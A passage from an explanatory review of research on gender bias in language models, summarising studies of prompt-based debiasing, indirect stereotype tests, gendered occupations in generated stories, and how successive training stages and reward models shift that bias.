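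Llama 3 8B improved for a different reason. Its bias fell from 27.73% to 7.30% on sentences with only one grammatical answer, although it rose slightly on ambiguous sentences, from 46.01% to 48.69%. Its error rate also dropped, from 33% to 9% when the correct answer went against the stereotype and from 6% to 2% when it fitted the stereotype. Users of a product would notice that improvement, but the correlation of 0.98 does not reflect it.

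### Asking for fairness and changing the examples

Mackraz and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias with 11 prompts that called for fair or careful answers, with wording such as "Please write a completion that promotes gender equality", and to increase it with four that called for sexist ones. The table shows aggregate selection bias for the most effective prompt of each kind, without worked examples. It again omits Mistral, whose figure for the plain prompt is unreliable.

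| Model | Plain prompt | Best fairness prompt | Most biased prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.79% | 25.83% | 32.79% |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.88% | 11.81% | 18.48% |
| Falcon 40B | 28.23% | 29.72% | 39.50% |

For two of the three models, even the best fairness prompt slightly increased bias. The best prompt for Llama 3 70B told it to consider only grammar and ignore stereotypes. This reduced bias from 11.18% to 9.71%, but only when combined with worked examples. Prompts asking for sexism had a larger effect than prompts asking for fairness. Across all models and prompts, the correlation with the upstream test stayed between 0.92 and 0.98.

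Worked examples had more influence when there were many of them. The second study gave Llama 3 8B up to 100 examples. Their correct answers fitted the stereotype, went against it, or were a mixture that included "Unknown". The accuracy column covers only the sentences with one grammatical answer.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Selection bias | Correlation with the upstream test |
|---|---|---|---|
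| None | 94.93% | 27.79% | 0.98 |
| 100 that fit the stereotype | 96.93% | 30.64% | 0.97 |
| 100 mixed | 83.12% | 18.25% | 0.91 |
| 100 against the stereotype | 90.51% | 20.55% | 0.92 |
| 100 against it, mostly on the most biased occupations | 88.73% | 15.13% | 0.91 |

*Bias after Prompting* emphasizes that the correlation never fell below 0.90, but the last set of examples cut the bias by almost half. On unambiguous sentences, it often reversed the direction of the bias for individual occupations, including carpenter. On ambiguous sentences, the bias shrank but did not reverse. The last set also lowered accuracy by about six points, and the improvement depended on knowing in advance which occupations the model was most biased about.

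### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The models that both studies describe as pre-trained had already been instruction-tuned. The models' upstream scores therefore reflect both pre-training and some post-training, and the main results show only how prompting affects instruction-tuned models.

The second study checked this by testing the base versions of two of the models. Instruction tuning lowered the upstream selection bias of Mistral 7B from 40.87% to 34.06% and that of Falcon 40B from 30.93% to 29.46%. The pattern across occupations hardly changed, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. Prompting the base versions directly also preserved the pattern, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. The occupational pattern therefore probably dates from pre-training, at least in these two models. The study treated post-training as a single step, whereas later work measured a model after each stage.

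The effect of instruction tuning on the size of the bias is less clear. With a plain prompt, Falcon's selection bias was 23.81% before tuning and 28.23% after. Its accuracy also rose from 79% to 93%, so the base version may have seemed less biased partly because it made more random errors.

This stability is compatible with the finding that post-trained models write many more female characters than base models, a shift that selection bias doesn't measure. A model could start making most of its fictional doctors women and still link "he" to the doctor when the alternative is a nurse.

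The studies also do not establish that pre-training causes the bias in the prompted model. Sivakumar and colleagues state that they make "no claims about causality" and demonstrate transfer through correlation. In one of their smaller experiments, they took a first step towards a causal test by altering the bias inside Mistral 7B. They identified the attention heads (components that control how much each word draws on the others) that responded most differently to stereotyped and unstereotyped pairs of pronoun and occupation. Replacing the output of the ten most biased heads with their average reduced the upstream selection bias from 34.06% to 26.95%, but they did not report the effect on prompted answers.

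### Prompts as a remedy

The second study also compared more elaborate ways of removing bias by prompting. Prompting Llama 3 8B to explain possible stereotypes or to reconsider its answer slightly increased its selection bias, from 27.79% to between 28.48% and 29.59%. Prompting it to reason step by step before answering increased the bias to 34.41%. The paper's discussion presents step-by-step reasoning as the fairest of the prompting methods, although it produced more bias than the other two kinds of prompt.

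Two other methods had large effects. One replaces terms in the sentence with neutral placeholders, gets an answer, and then repeats the question with the original terms, so that the model can infer the facts before the prompt includes the words that trigger the stereotype. The other opens the prompt with a reversed stereotype, such as "most flutists are men, and most drummers are women" or the same claim with "all". The table shows aggregate selection bias and, in brackets, the correlation with the upstream test.

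| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Falcon 40B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 27.79% (0.98) | 9.88% (0.94) | 28.23% (0.97) | – (0.98) |
| Placeholders first | 5.67% (0.69) | 5.98% (0.88) | 17.98% (0.93) | 16.39% (0.95) |
| Reversed stereotype, "most" | 9.33% (−0.47) | 18.12% (−0.74) | 12.27% (0.58) | 19.86% (−0.62) |
| Reversed stereotype, "all" | 18.05% (−0.62) | 28.96% (−0.80) | 15.48% (0.87) | 15.88% (−0.56) |

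Placeholders reduced the amount of bias by between 36% and 80% in every model with a usable baseline. The correlation stayed high for three of the four models, however, so Sivakumar and colleagues' conclusion that no method consistently prevents transfer holds when transfer is measured by correlation. Placeholders also require more than one request per question, and they reduced Falcon's accuracy on unambiguous sentences from 93% to 77%.

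Correlation is just as misleading for the reversed stereotypes. In Llama 3 70B, the version with "all" almost tripled the amount of bias and reversed its direction, but its correlation of −0.80 looks like a complete break with the upstream bias. To use this method, a developer would also have to know every occupation that might come up and give the model a false statement about each.

The study suggests that prompts work better on models with stronger reasoning, because the two Llama models scored higher than Falcon and Mistral on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Four models are too few to show this, and placeholders lowered the correlation more in the smaller Llama than in the larger one.

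Studies of other tasks have mostly reached similar conclusions about prompts. Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, found that meaningful reductions in bias required further training. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reported that asking for brief reasons made demographic bias slightly worse on average in a hiring test based on Singapore. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Model*, warned of a potential "false prosperity" in prompt-based debiasing and called for better ways of measuring bias.

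A prompt that works in a test may also fail in a real application, where the input contains much more. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide which job applicants to interview. Each prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. With a short, simple prompt, the models showed little bias. When they added a company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates for applicants of different races or genders differed by up to 12%.

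When the models showed a gender bias in judging the information technology résumés, they favoured women, although a simple stereotype about who does that work would have favoured men. A developer who tested only for bias towards men could have missed this. Reading the models' written reasoning would not have helped, because the biased decisions came with neutral-sounding justifications.

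## Chat models that pass direct tests and keep indirect stereotypes, 2024 to 2026

Developers train chat models not to make sexist statements, and direct tests suggest that the training works. These tests ask a model whether it agrees with a gender stereotype, or ask a question that can be answered only by relying on one. An indirect test sets a task that seems unrelated to bias, such as pairing words or writing a story, and checks many responses for a gender pattern.

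GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, did well on direct tests. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave it questions about social groups without enough information to answer them, and it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. It also overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". Yet when asked which member of a couple should run a management workshop, it usually picked the man.

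### Word pairs and workshops

Bai and colleagues wanted tests that work on commercial models, whose internal vectors are secret. Their word association test adapts the Implicit Association Test, the psychological test that also inspired WEAT. The prompt gives the model a shuffled list of words, such as "wedding" and "office", and asks it to write one of two labels, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each word.

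In one version, the labels were "girl" and "boy" and the words were 14 school subjects. The table shows one of GPT-4's responses.

| Label | Humanities and arts | Sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Girl | English, humanities, music, arts, literature | biology, chemistry |
| Boy | philosophy, history | physics, astronomy, engineering, math, geology |

The score for this version is

Bias = share of the girl's words that are humanities + share of the boy's words that are sciences − 1

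The score for this response is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. A score of 1 means a perfect split along stereotyped lines, 0 means no pattern, and −1 means a perfect reversal. A model that wrote "girl" after most words of both kinds would still score about 0, so a general preference for one gender doesn't raise the score. The paper describes this response as making GPT-4 250% more likely to associate science with boys, but five words against two is 2.5 times as many, or 150% more.

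The relative decision test checks for the same associations in small practical choices. The model first writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple, and then decides who should lead each of their two workshops, one on weddings and one on management. The score is the share of decisions that fit the stereotype, so an unbiased model would score 0.5 over many trials.

The researchers ran 33,600 prompts on eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and versions of Llama 2. The prompts covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In the word test, all eight models linked science with boys, and on average the models moderately associated women with home, the humanities and powerlessness. In the decision test, the models tended to have men lead career workshops, take leadership roles and study science. Only the smallest Llama 2 model did not show this pattern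 for workshops. The models were less biased in the decision test than in the word test, partly because their decisions varied more from one trial to the next.

Larger models had stronger word associations. Bai and colleagues suggest that alignment training may have erased some information from the small models that the large ones retained. Small models may also follow the instructions less reliably, and random answers would bring their scores closer to 0. Despite safety training, the models refused only about 20% of the decision prompts and none of the word lists. GPT-4 missed most of the bias in its own responses when the researchers asked it to check them.

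### How much a forced choice reveals

GPT-4's answers were less biased when the prompt concerned one person at a time. When the question was whether female students should study science, the answer was yes in 91% of cases, compared with 100% for the humanities. The stereotype was much stronger when GPT-4 had to assign one subject to a woman and the other to a man. With two people and two roles, even a slight preference can determine both assignments. The two-person format is more realistic for a program that ranks job applicants, and the one-person format is more realistic for a chatbot that advises one student.

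Bai and colleagues also tested whether the word associations predict the decisions. In a regression on GPT-4's answers about all four social categories, an increase of 1 in the word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68, which would raise a probability of 50% to 73%.

This link is weaker evidence than it seems because GPT-4 completed both tasks in the same prompt. It may have given Julia the wedding workshop because it had just paired her with "wedding". The decision task also closely mirrors the word task, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit its relevance to real use. The experiment shows that the two answers are correlated within a conversation, but not that a model's word score would predict its behavior in an unrelated product.

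### The doctor becomes a woman

Models have more freedom when they generate biographies and stories, and these texts show how their portrayal of doctors has changed. Earlier systems mostly associated doctors with men, and the chat models that Kotek, Dockum and Sun tested in 2023 still did.

Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B for biographies and character descriptions in 63 occupations, without specifying gender. They inferred each person's gender from pronouns and titles such as "Mr". Women outnumbered men on average, even in occupations where most real workers are men, and the newer models wrote about women more often than GPT-3.5 did. The exceptions, which did not include doctors, were manual and technical jobs such as plumber, carpenter and technician, where the share of women hardly changed.

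Jobs that already had a female majority also gained women. Mickel and colleagues take this as a sign that developers tried to increase the number of women rather than balance the genders. This remains a guess because OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained GPT-4o mini.

In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues asked ten chat models only for the opening of a story and the main character's full name. They kept the request plain because a model might change its behavior if a test is obviously about gender. Averaged across occupations, the share of men in the stories was 14 to 29 percentage points lower than in the US workforce, depending on the model. Women were the majority in many occupations, including law, but the order of jobs from most male to most female was still familiar.

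The strength of the stereotype varied more between models than the paper's title, *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, suggests. Gemini 1.5 Pro's ranking of jobs correlated with people's ratings at 0.46, compared with 0.74 for Gemma 2 2B, although Gemini's stories, too, had fewer men than the labour-force baseline.

*Generating the Modal Worker* describes another way a stereotype can persist even when there are more women. It compares over 1.5 million fictional workers from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium with US labour statistics. The models usually gave nearly everyone in an occupation the same gender. Plotted against the real share of women, the models' share forms an S-shaped curve. Moderate majorities become extreme ones, so an occupation that is 65% female in reality might be almost entirely female in the output. This stereotype is stronger than the real workforce would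 support, whichever gender is more common overall.

The gender a model gives a doctor also depends on the task. GPT-4o wrote mostly female characters in the stories that Chen and colleagues collected, but typically called a doctor "he" when it rewrote existing texts for ProText. Nobody has shown why the results differ. Training on requests for fictional characters may have changed how models invent people without changing how they interpret people in existing texts.

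### How the biographies describe women

A model could write biographies of equal numbers of male and female doctors and still describe them differently. To check this, Mickel and colleagues generated more biographies until they had at least 100 of each gender for an occupation and prompt. They then listed the words significantly more common for women than for men in the same occupation, and vice versa. Without comparing within an occupation, "patients" might look like a female word simply because more of the nurses are women.

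They made the same lists for biographies whose prompts specified a woman or a man. Earlier research had already found stereotypes in text of that kind. They wanted to find out whether the same differences also appear when the model chooses the gender itself.

The paper answers it with a score based on word vectors. For each word on a list S, it finds the closest word on another list and measures the distance between them as 1 minus their cosine. Averaging these distances gives d, and the score is

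Score(S) = d(S, list for specified women) − d(S, list for specified men)

As an invented example, if the words for women whose gender the model chose are on average 0.2 from the list for specified women and 0.5 from the list for specified men, the score is −0.3. The negative sign means that the words are closer to the descriptions of specified women. All three models showed a significant difference in this direction between women and men. GPT-4o mini wrote more women than GPT-3.5, and its descriptions also followed the gendered vocabulary more closely on average.

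Words about care, empathy, appearance and yoga were more typical of women, while words about sports such as basketball and golf were more typical of men. For example, a female doctor might be described as compassionate and inspiring, and a male doctor as someone who plays golf. Contrary to the stereotype, words about family were more typical of men.

Some other findings are harder to judge. Words about academic achievement and excellence were also more typical of women, which many readers would consider flattering. Mickel and colleagues count them as a possible harm because, together with words such as "resilience", they can imply that women succeed through individual effort alone and that institutions need not change. This is a political argument, and a reader could reject it and still accept the rest of the study.

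The score also uses only the words that differ significantly, so it doesn't measure how much of a biography is gendered. Two biographies could be almost identical apart from a few such words. The study excludes occupations in which either gender had fewer than 10% of the biographies, so it can't compare descriptions in the most gender-imbalanced jobs. It shows that models describe women and men differently without being told to, but not how noticeable the difference would be to a reader.

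### Has training overcorrected?

Some researchers see the large number of women as a new bias created by efforts to remove the old one. Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, gave three OpenAI models sentences in the style of a young schoolchild, with spelling mistakes, and asked for the name, age and gender of a possible writer. The sentences came in 20 pairs, each with a stereotypically feminine and a stereotypically masculine version, such as wanting to be a nurse or a firefighter. Three of the pairs mentioned gender openly as a check.

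The researchers repeated each request ten times. Their index measures how far the answers depart from the stereotype. The table shows this index converted into the share of writers who were girls, counting each non-binary writer as half.

| Model | Girls, feminine sentences | Girls, masculine sentences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95.0% | 53.5% | 41.5 points |
| GPT-4 | 95.7% | 31.2% | 64.5 points |
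| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 25.0% | 72.3 points |

The models often portrayed girls playing football but almost never boys doing ballet. GPT-3.5 sometimes cited "diversity" when the researchers asked about its choices. Fulgu and Capraro conclude that training has made the models more likely to put women in masculine roles, but not men in feminine ones.

The last column suggests a different reading of the trend, in which the newest model overcorrected the least but stereotyped the most on these sentences. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the models gave fewer masculine sentences to girls, so the surplus of girls shrank, but the difference between the two kinds of sentence grew. GPT-3.5 always made the future firefighter a girl, while GPT-4o always chose a boy.

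In the same study, Fulgu and Capraro asked GPT-4 whether various acts would be acceptable to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Harassing a woman scored 1.00, harassing a man 3.34, and sacrificing a person's life 3.61. For torture, the victim's gender made no significant difference. In a more detailed story about a bomb disposal expert, GPT-4 rated a woman's violence against a man at 6.40 and a man's violence against a woman at 1.75.

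When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rank the acts by how wrong they are, its ranking did not depend on gender, and harassment came last. Bai and colleagues found the same split between direct and indirect tests, but here the answers to the indirect test disadvantage men. Fulgu and Capraro attribute the bias to fine-tuning because the bias was strongest for harassment and abuse, which are central to public debate about women's equality. However, they did not test a version of GPT-4 without that training. Repeating a handful of prompts 20 or 50 times shows only that the model answers those prompts consistently. A broader test needs many situations, like the matched short stories with male and female characters that Bajaj, Lei and colleagues (2024) wrote to study moral opinions.

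Later evidence supports part of the argument. In *GenderBench*, Pikuliak (2025) collected 14 tests of gender bias and ran them on 12 chat models. The accompanying report, GenderBench (2025), concludes that the models treated women and men equally or treated women better, which it calls overcorrection. The models tended to side with the woman in couples' arguments and wrote more female characters than male ones.

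The biographies skew towards women and describe them in stereotyped ways, and Pikuliak found that the models mostly reserved male characters for stereotypically male roles and traits. "Overcorrection" is therefore an incomplete description, because it suggests a single bias that has moved too far in the other direction. Reducing the number of women would correct the skew but leave the stereotypes in place. Adding more women wouldn't remove them either, and Mickel and colleagues warn that it could spread the stereotyped descriptions further.

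### What tests of occupations leave out

All of these studies examine how models treat women and men. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, argue that harm can also come from how a model defines gender. A model might associate doctors equally with men and women and still equate being a woman with having a uterus. This excludes transgender women and some women who are not transgender, as does equating womanhood with the ability to conceive.

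Researchers have sometimes built this assumption into their methods. When Bolukbasi and colleagues removed gender from word vectors in 2016, they deliberately kept an analogy linking "he" to prostate cancer and "she" to ovarian cancer. Hafner and colleagues also cite a survey of 176 papers on gender bias in language technology. Over 93% of those papers treated gender as binary.

Researchers tested 16 pre-trained models, including versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, Llama and Mistral. They gave each model sentence openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and compared the probabilities of "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary" and three other terms. The largest model in each of the five families always gave its highest probability to "a man" or "a woman". Larger models connected gender with biological sex more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between model size and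 the strength of the connection.

Some models gave terms such as "genderqueer" a lower probability than random nouns such as "windscreen". Hafner and colleagues think these models may not have learned that the words refer to people. The terms' rarity could be another reason, because a model predicts an uncommon word in several pieces and multiplies their probabilities.

The test for illness largely avoids that problem by comparing the same illness after two different openings:

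Association = log P(illness | "The person who is transgender has") − log P(illness | "The person who is a man has")

For example, if the probability of "depression" were 0.002 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second (both invented numbers), the association would be log 4, or 1.39. Across 110 illnesses, the models consistently associated transgender and other gender-diverse identities more strongly with mental illness than with physical illness. Only some of the models did so for women. The strongest associations included several diagnoses, among them post-traumatic stress, panic disorder and anorexia, so the result doesn't depend on one condition that often appears in texts about transgender people.

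The study tested base models, not chat assistants, so it shows what an assistant may inherit from pre-training but not what it would tell a patient. The biographies suggest a related gap in finished assistants. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 included no non-binary people in any of the 63 occupations, and GPT-4o mini included none in 35 of them.

### Does a word game matter in real use?

Pairing "Ben" with "office" harms nobody. The prompt requires an association and offers no neutral answer, so a model might reasonably give the words that people connect. Bai and colleagues themselves argue that a model with no such associations would be undesirable, because it might be unable to recognise a stereotype. They recommend using the word test as an early warning that calls for further investigation.

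GenderBench tests the same models on word-game tasks and more practical ones, so the results can be compared. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 12 models. Each measure runs from 0 to its own theoretical maximum of 1, so the same number can mean different things in different rows.

| Task | What a high score means | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree with statements about gender | Agreeing with stereotypes | 0.02–0.09 |
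| Say who is likelier to make a remark such as "I am emotional": men, women or neither | Choosing the stereotyped gender | 0.11–0.69 |
| Invent a character with a given job | Matching gender to the job's stereotype | 0.57–0.84 |
| Write reference letters and other business documents | Using stereotyped vocabulary | 0.00–0.02 |
| Accept or reject a job applicant | Following job stereotypes | 0.00–0.03 |
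| Judge an argument between a couple | Favouring one gender | 0.13–0.64 |

The results support the objection for hiring decisions. Models with strong associations between gender and jobs barely used them when judging applicants. The highest scores mostly come from tasks that give the model little else to base its choice on, whereas an applicant's profile provides better evidence.

The objection is weaker for writing. Users do ask chat models to invent characters, so a stereotype in those stories is already part of the application's output and needs no further link to a decision. Low bias scores on hiring tests may also not hold outside a short test prompt, as Karvonen and Marks found when they added realistic details about the employer.

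Published research may exaggerate the problem. Pikuliak suspects that researchers adjust their experiments until they find a bias, and that models' good results therefore go unreported. For this reason, he included tests that models pass. Results may also depend on whether a model reasons before answering. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reran the word association test on models that do, and reported that reasoning reduces the bias in some cases but not all.

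A practical test can also miss a bias. *Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (2026) had six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, assess insurance claims from people of different genders. With the full information that a conventional audit would provide, no model treated men and women significantly differently. Under other versions of the prompt, three of the models showed significant gender disparities, almost all involving claimants who were non-binary or had not stated their gender. GPT-4o awarded people of unstated gender $128 to $288 more when the claimant's name was included, but favoured non-binary claimants when it was not.

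## What each stage of training changes, 2024 to 2026

Researchers must test earlier versions of a chat model, as well as the finished one, to find which stage of training made the doctors in its stories women or kept the carpenters men. Few developers release those versions, but the developer of OLMo 3 did. Gadhia and colleagues collected 19,200 short stories from four successive versions of the OLMo 3 model with 7 billion weights: the base model, then the versions produced by supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

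### Stories about workers of unstated gender

Each prompt gave a worker one of 15 occupations and said whether the worker had attended university. Half of the stories came from prompts that also stated the worker's gender. The rest came from prompts that left it out and asked for missing details such as a name, gender and ethnicity. A second language model then labelled the worker in each story as male, female or neither. Where the prompt had stated a gender, the label matched it 90.5% of the time.

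When the prompt didn't specify gender, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning as in the base model, 2.77 times as high after preference training and 3.14 times as high after reinforcement learning. These figures exclude stories that gave no sign of gender.

The table applies the three ratios to invented starting shares. A share of 30% means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 3.14 gives odds of 1.35, which convert back to a share of 1.35 / (1 + 1.35), or 57%.

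| Women in the base model's stories | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 30% | 50% | 54% | 57% |
| 90% | 95% | 96% | 97% |

An occupation that starts at 30% female ends with a female majority, while one that starts at 1% female stays almost entirely male, so the shift toward women doesn't remove the stereotype of which jobs men do.

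Occupation had a much larger effect than training stage. The odds that a character was female were 0.006 times as high for carpenters as for artists, 1.10 times as high for doctors, 7.40 times for nurses and 8.21 times for secretaries. The odds for nurses were almost seven times those for doctors, and the odds for secretaries were more than a thousand times those for carpenters.

The regression behind these figures assumes that each stage multiplies the odds by the same factor in every occupation, so it cannot detect whether post-training narrowed the gap between occupations such as carpenter and nurse. The raw shares are better evidence that the stereotype persisted, because male-dominated occupations remained the least likely to get female characters.

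The first step is also harder to interpret than the later ones, because the wording of the prompt changed with it. The base model continued a text that ended with an opening such as "The carpenter is", while the other versions followed an instruction to write a story. This step accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total shift on the regression's logarithmic scale. The three post-trained versions received identical prompts, and the odds rose by 36% from the first to the last. The uncertainty ranges of their estimates overlap widely, so the steady rise from stage to stage is less certain than the overall shift.

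Post-training reversed the direction of the skew in the earlier OLMo 7B, but not in OLMo 3. In nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers first considered, the base version of OLMo 3 already overrepresented women relative to the US workforce.

An application maker's settings can matter about as much as a stage of training. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and higher temperatures produced fewer female characters. According to the regression, raising the temperature across the study's range, from 0.2 to 1.0, would multiply the odds of a female character by about 0.4, undoing most of the increase from post-training.

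### Stories about workers of stated gender

When the prompt stated the worker's gender, Gadhia and colleagues compared the stories themselves. One of their measures was semantic diversity, or how much the content of stories from the same prompt varies. They calculated it by turning each story into a vector and averaging the distances between the vectors.

The base model's stories about women were 0.23 standard deviations more varied than its stories about men. Supervised fine-tuning raised the variety of stories about men by 0.99 standard deviations and the variety of stories about women by 0.27. This left the stories about women less varied by about 0.5 standard deviations, and the gap stayed near that size through the later stages. Less variety can be a sign of stereotyping, since a writer who relies on a stereotype keeps returning to the same material, but this measure does not identify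 that material.

Post-training also made the stories less positive in tone, with a larger drop in stories about men. In the base model, stories about women and men were almost equally positive. After post-training, those about women were 0.44 standard deviations more positive. A more positive tone can be a stereotype, but it is not an obvious disadvantage.

The gap in variety did not appear when the model chose the gender itself. A product that inserts a patient's or employee's gender into its prompt could therefore show a difference that a test with unstated gender would miss. Gender only slightly influenced how favourably the stories portrayed people. On that measure, teachers and mechanics differed by 2.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 between women and men in the base model.

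### Ten pairs of models choosing between applicants

The OLMo 3 results cover only one model family and one task, stories. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compares ten pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. Each model repeatedly chose between two job applicants with different qualifications, whose résumés stated their gender, race and disability status.

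Post-training increased the advantage of female applicants by 396%, but this percentage exaggerates the change because the initial advantage was so small. The paper's figures imply that the base models chose a woman over an equally qualified man about 50.6% of the time, and the instruction-tuned models did so about 53% of the time.

Post-training also increased the influence of qualifications, by 235% to 352% depending on the qualification. The base models had hardly responded to the résumés, so much of the growth in the gender effect may have come from the models no longer choosing almost at random. The weight of gender relative to qualifications rose by 10% to 48%.

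The pattern resembles the one in the OLMo 3 stories. The advantage for women grew fairly evenly across occupations, though more in better-paid ones, so the change was mainly in skew.

### Looking for the cause in the fine-tuning data

Gadhia and colleagues counted about 2.41 million female words, such as "she" and "mother", and 2.24 million male ones in the supervised fine-tuning examples published by the Allen Institute for AI. This surplus of 7.7% is too small to explain the shift. If the odds of a female character had risen in proportion, they would have increased by a factor of 1.08 rather than 2.31. The examples also linked most of the 15 occupations to men more often than to women, which should have pushed the model toward male characters.

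These counts don't rule out other explanations within the same data. They cover examples of every kind, so millions of other words could mask an excess of women that occurs only in the fictional stories. The occupation labels also came from the users' side of each example, whereas supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model to produce the responses.

Wang and colleagues examined a narrower part of the data, the 110,295 examples that teach OLMo 3 to handle unsafe requests. About 5.8% of these, some 6,400 examples, mention gender. They make up 0.3% of the whole fine-tuning set. The researchers also counted examples that argue for a group's equal standing and found fewer for disability than for gender or race. Across their ten pairs of models, post-training increased the advantages of female and Black applicants and worsened the penalty for disabled applicants.

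That fits the idea that a small number of examples about equality can change how a model treats a group. However, the comparison covers three groups and uses training data from only one model family. A stronger test would be to retrain OLMo 3 without these examples and check whether the preference for women still appeared.

### Users' names before and after reinforcement learning

Outsiders usually cannot test the intermediate versions of commercial models, but OpenAI has compared some of its own. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) studied whether ChatGPT answers people differently depending on their names, which it can store from earlier conversations. They took the opening messages of real chats and generated responses for users with typically female and male names. They then used GPT-4o to assess whether the difference between two responses reflected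 a harmful stereotype.

Responses vary by chance, so a single pair proves little. If Mary gets advice to become a nurse and John to become a doctor, another attempt might produce the opposite. The score therefore subtracts one kind of pair from the other:

Net rate = share of pairs that follow a harmful stereotype − share that reverse it

As an invented example, if 1.2% of pairs followed a stereotype and 0.9% reversed it, the net rate would be 0.3%. On a sample of 50 pairs, GPT-4o's ratings for gender correlated at 0.86 with the average ratings of human judges. The best models from two other families did about as well, so the result probably does not depend on using an OpenAI model to grade output from OpenAI models.

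In the finished models, the net rate was below 0.1% for randomly chosen English chats. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where the older GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%.

Eloundou and colleagues then compared four finished models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, on 19 sets of prompts. The finished models' stereotype ratings were about a fifth as high overall, with reductions ranging from roughly threefold to twelvefold. In one example, when asked "What is 44:4", GPT-4o mini before reinforcement learning told a user named Melissa that this was a ratio of adults to infants and told a user named Anthony that it concerned chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model told both that the answer is 11.

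This study is the clearest evidence that a late stage of training can reduce a gender bias. However, both versions had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the study does not compare the assistant with the pre-trained model. The researchers also chose most of the tasks because those tasks showed bias, and they note that other late measures may have contributed to the reduction.

The score also measures only differences between users. A model that made every fictional nurse or every fictional doctor a woman, whoever asked for the story, would score 0. The fall in OpenAI's ratings is compatible with the rise in female characters in OLMo 3, because OpenAI's study varied the user's gender and the OLMo 3 study measured the gender of fictional characters.

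### Preference training can inherit from pre-training

Reinforcement learning often relies on a reward model, which scores responses in place of human raters. Developers build one by training an existing language model to give the higher score to whichever of two responses people preferred. Because the reward model starts out as a language model, its scores may reflect what it learned in pre-training as well as what the raters preferred.

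*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten published reward models with questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about achievement and ability, such as "success", higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever.

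Published reward models differ in their training data, so the researchers also trained their own from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. The difference between the two was widest at the start and narrowed during training on about 77,000 preference pairs, but then levelled off without closing. In runs on another dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs largely removed it.

That number does not apply to all reward models. Those built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. Two published models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and the method may also preserve the base model's preferences.

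The researchers started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, so some of the difference could come from the companies' own post-training. But the probabilities that the pre-trained versions gave these words already differed in the same direction. This supports the paper's claim that the preference dates from pre-training.

Christian and colleagues did not measure gender. Stereotypes commonly associate achievement with men and relationships with women, so a reward model might inherit a gender stereotype in the same way, but this has not been tested.

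A standard formula for this kind of training shows why it would matter. In the ideal case, reinforcement learning changes the probability of a response y as follows:

P(y) after = P(y) before × exp(β × reward for y) / Z

Here, β sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two stories differ only in whether the doctor is "she" or "he", Z cancels out:

Odds of "she" after = odds of "she" before × exp(β × (reward for "she" − reward for "he"))

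Suppose the model initially uses "she" in 20% of stories, which is odds of 0.25. A reward model that scores "she" and "he" stories equally leaves the odds at 0.25, so the imbalance remains. To produce an even split, it would have to favor "she" enough to multiply the odds by 4. If it has instead inherited a slight preference for "he" that multiplies the odds by 0.8, the share of "she" stories falls to 17%. Pre-training can thus affect the result through both the model being trained and the reward model that scores it.

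The formula also suggests how training could change skew without changing the stereotype. A reward that favours female characters equally in every occupation multiplies the odds of a female character by the same factor in each, which does not change the occupations' ranking. This may not be what happened in OLMo 3, because most of its shift came with supervised fine-tuning, which the formula does not describe. Its preference training used DPO, which aims for the ideal result the formula describes but needs no separate reward model.

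### Whether the association remains inside the model

Training might stop a model from expressing a stereotype by erasing the association, or by changing only how the model uses it. Researchers cannot tell which happened from outputs alone, so some have examined the vectors that a model computes while producing an answer.

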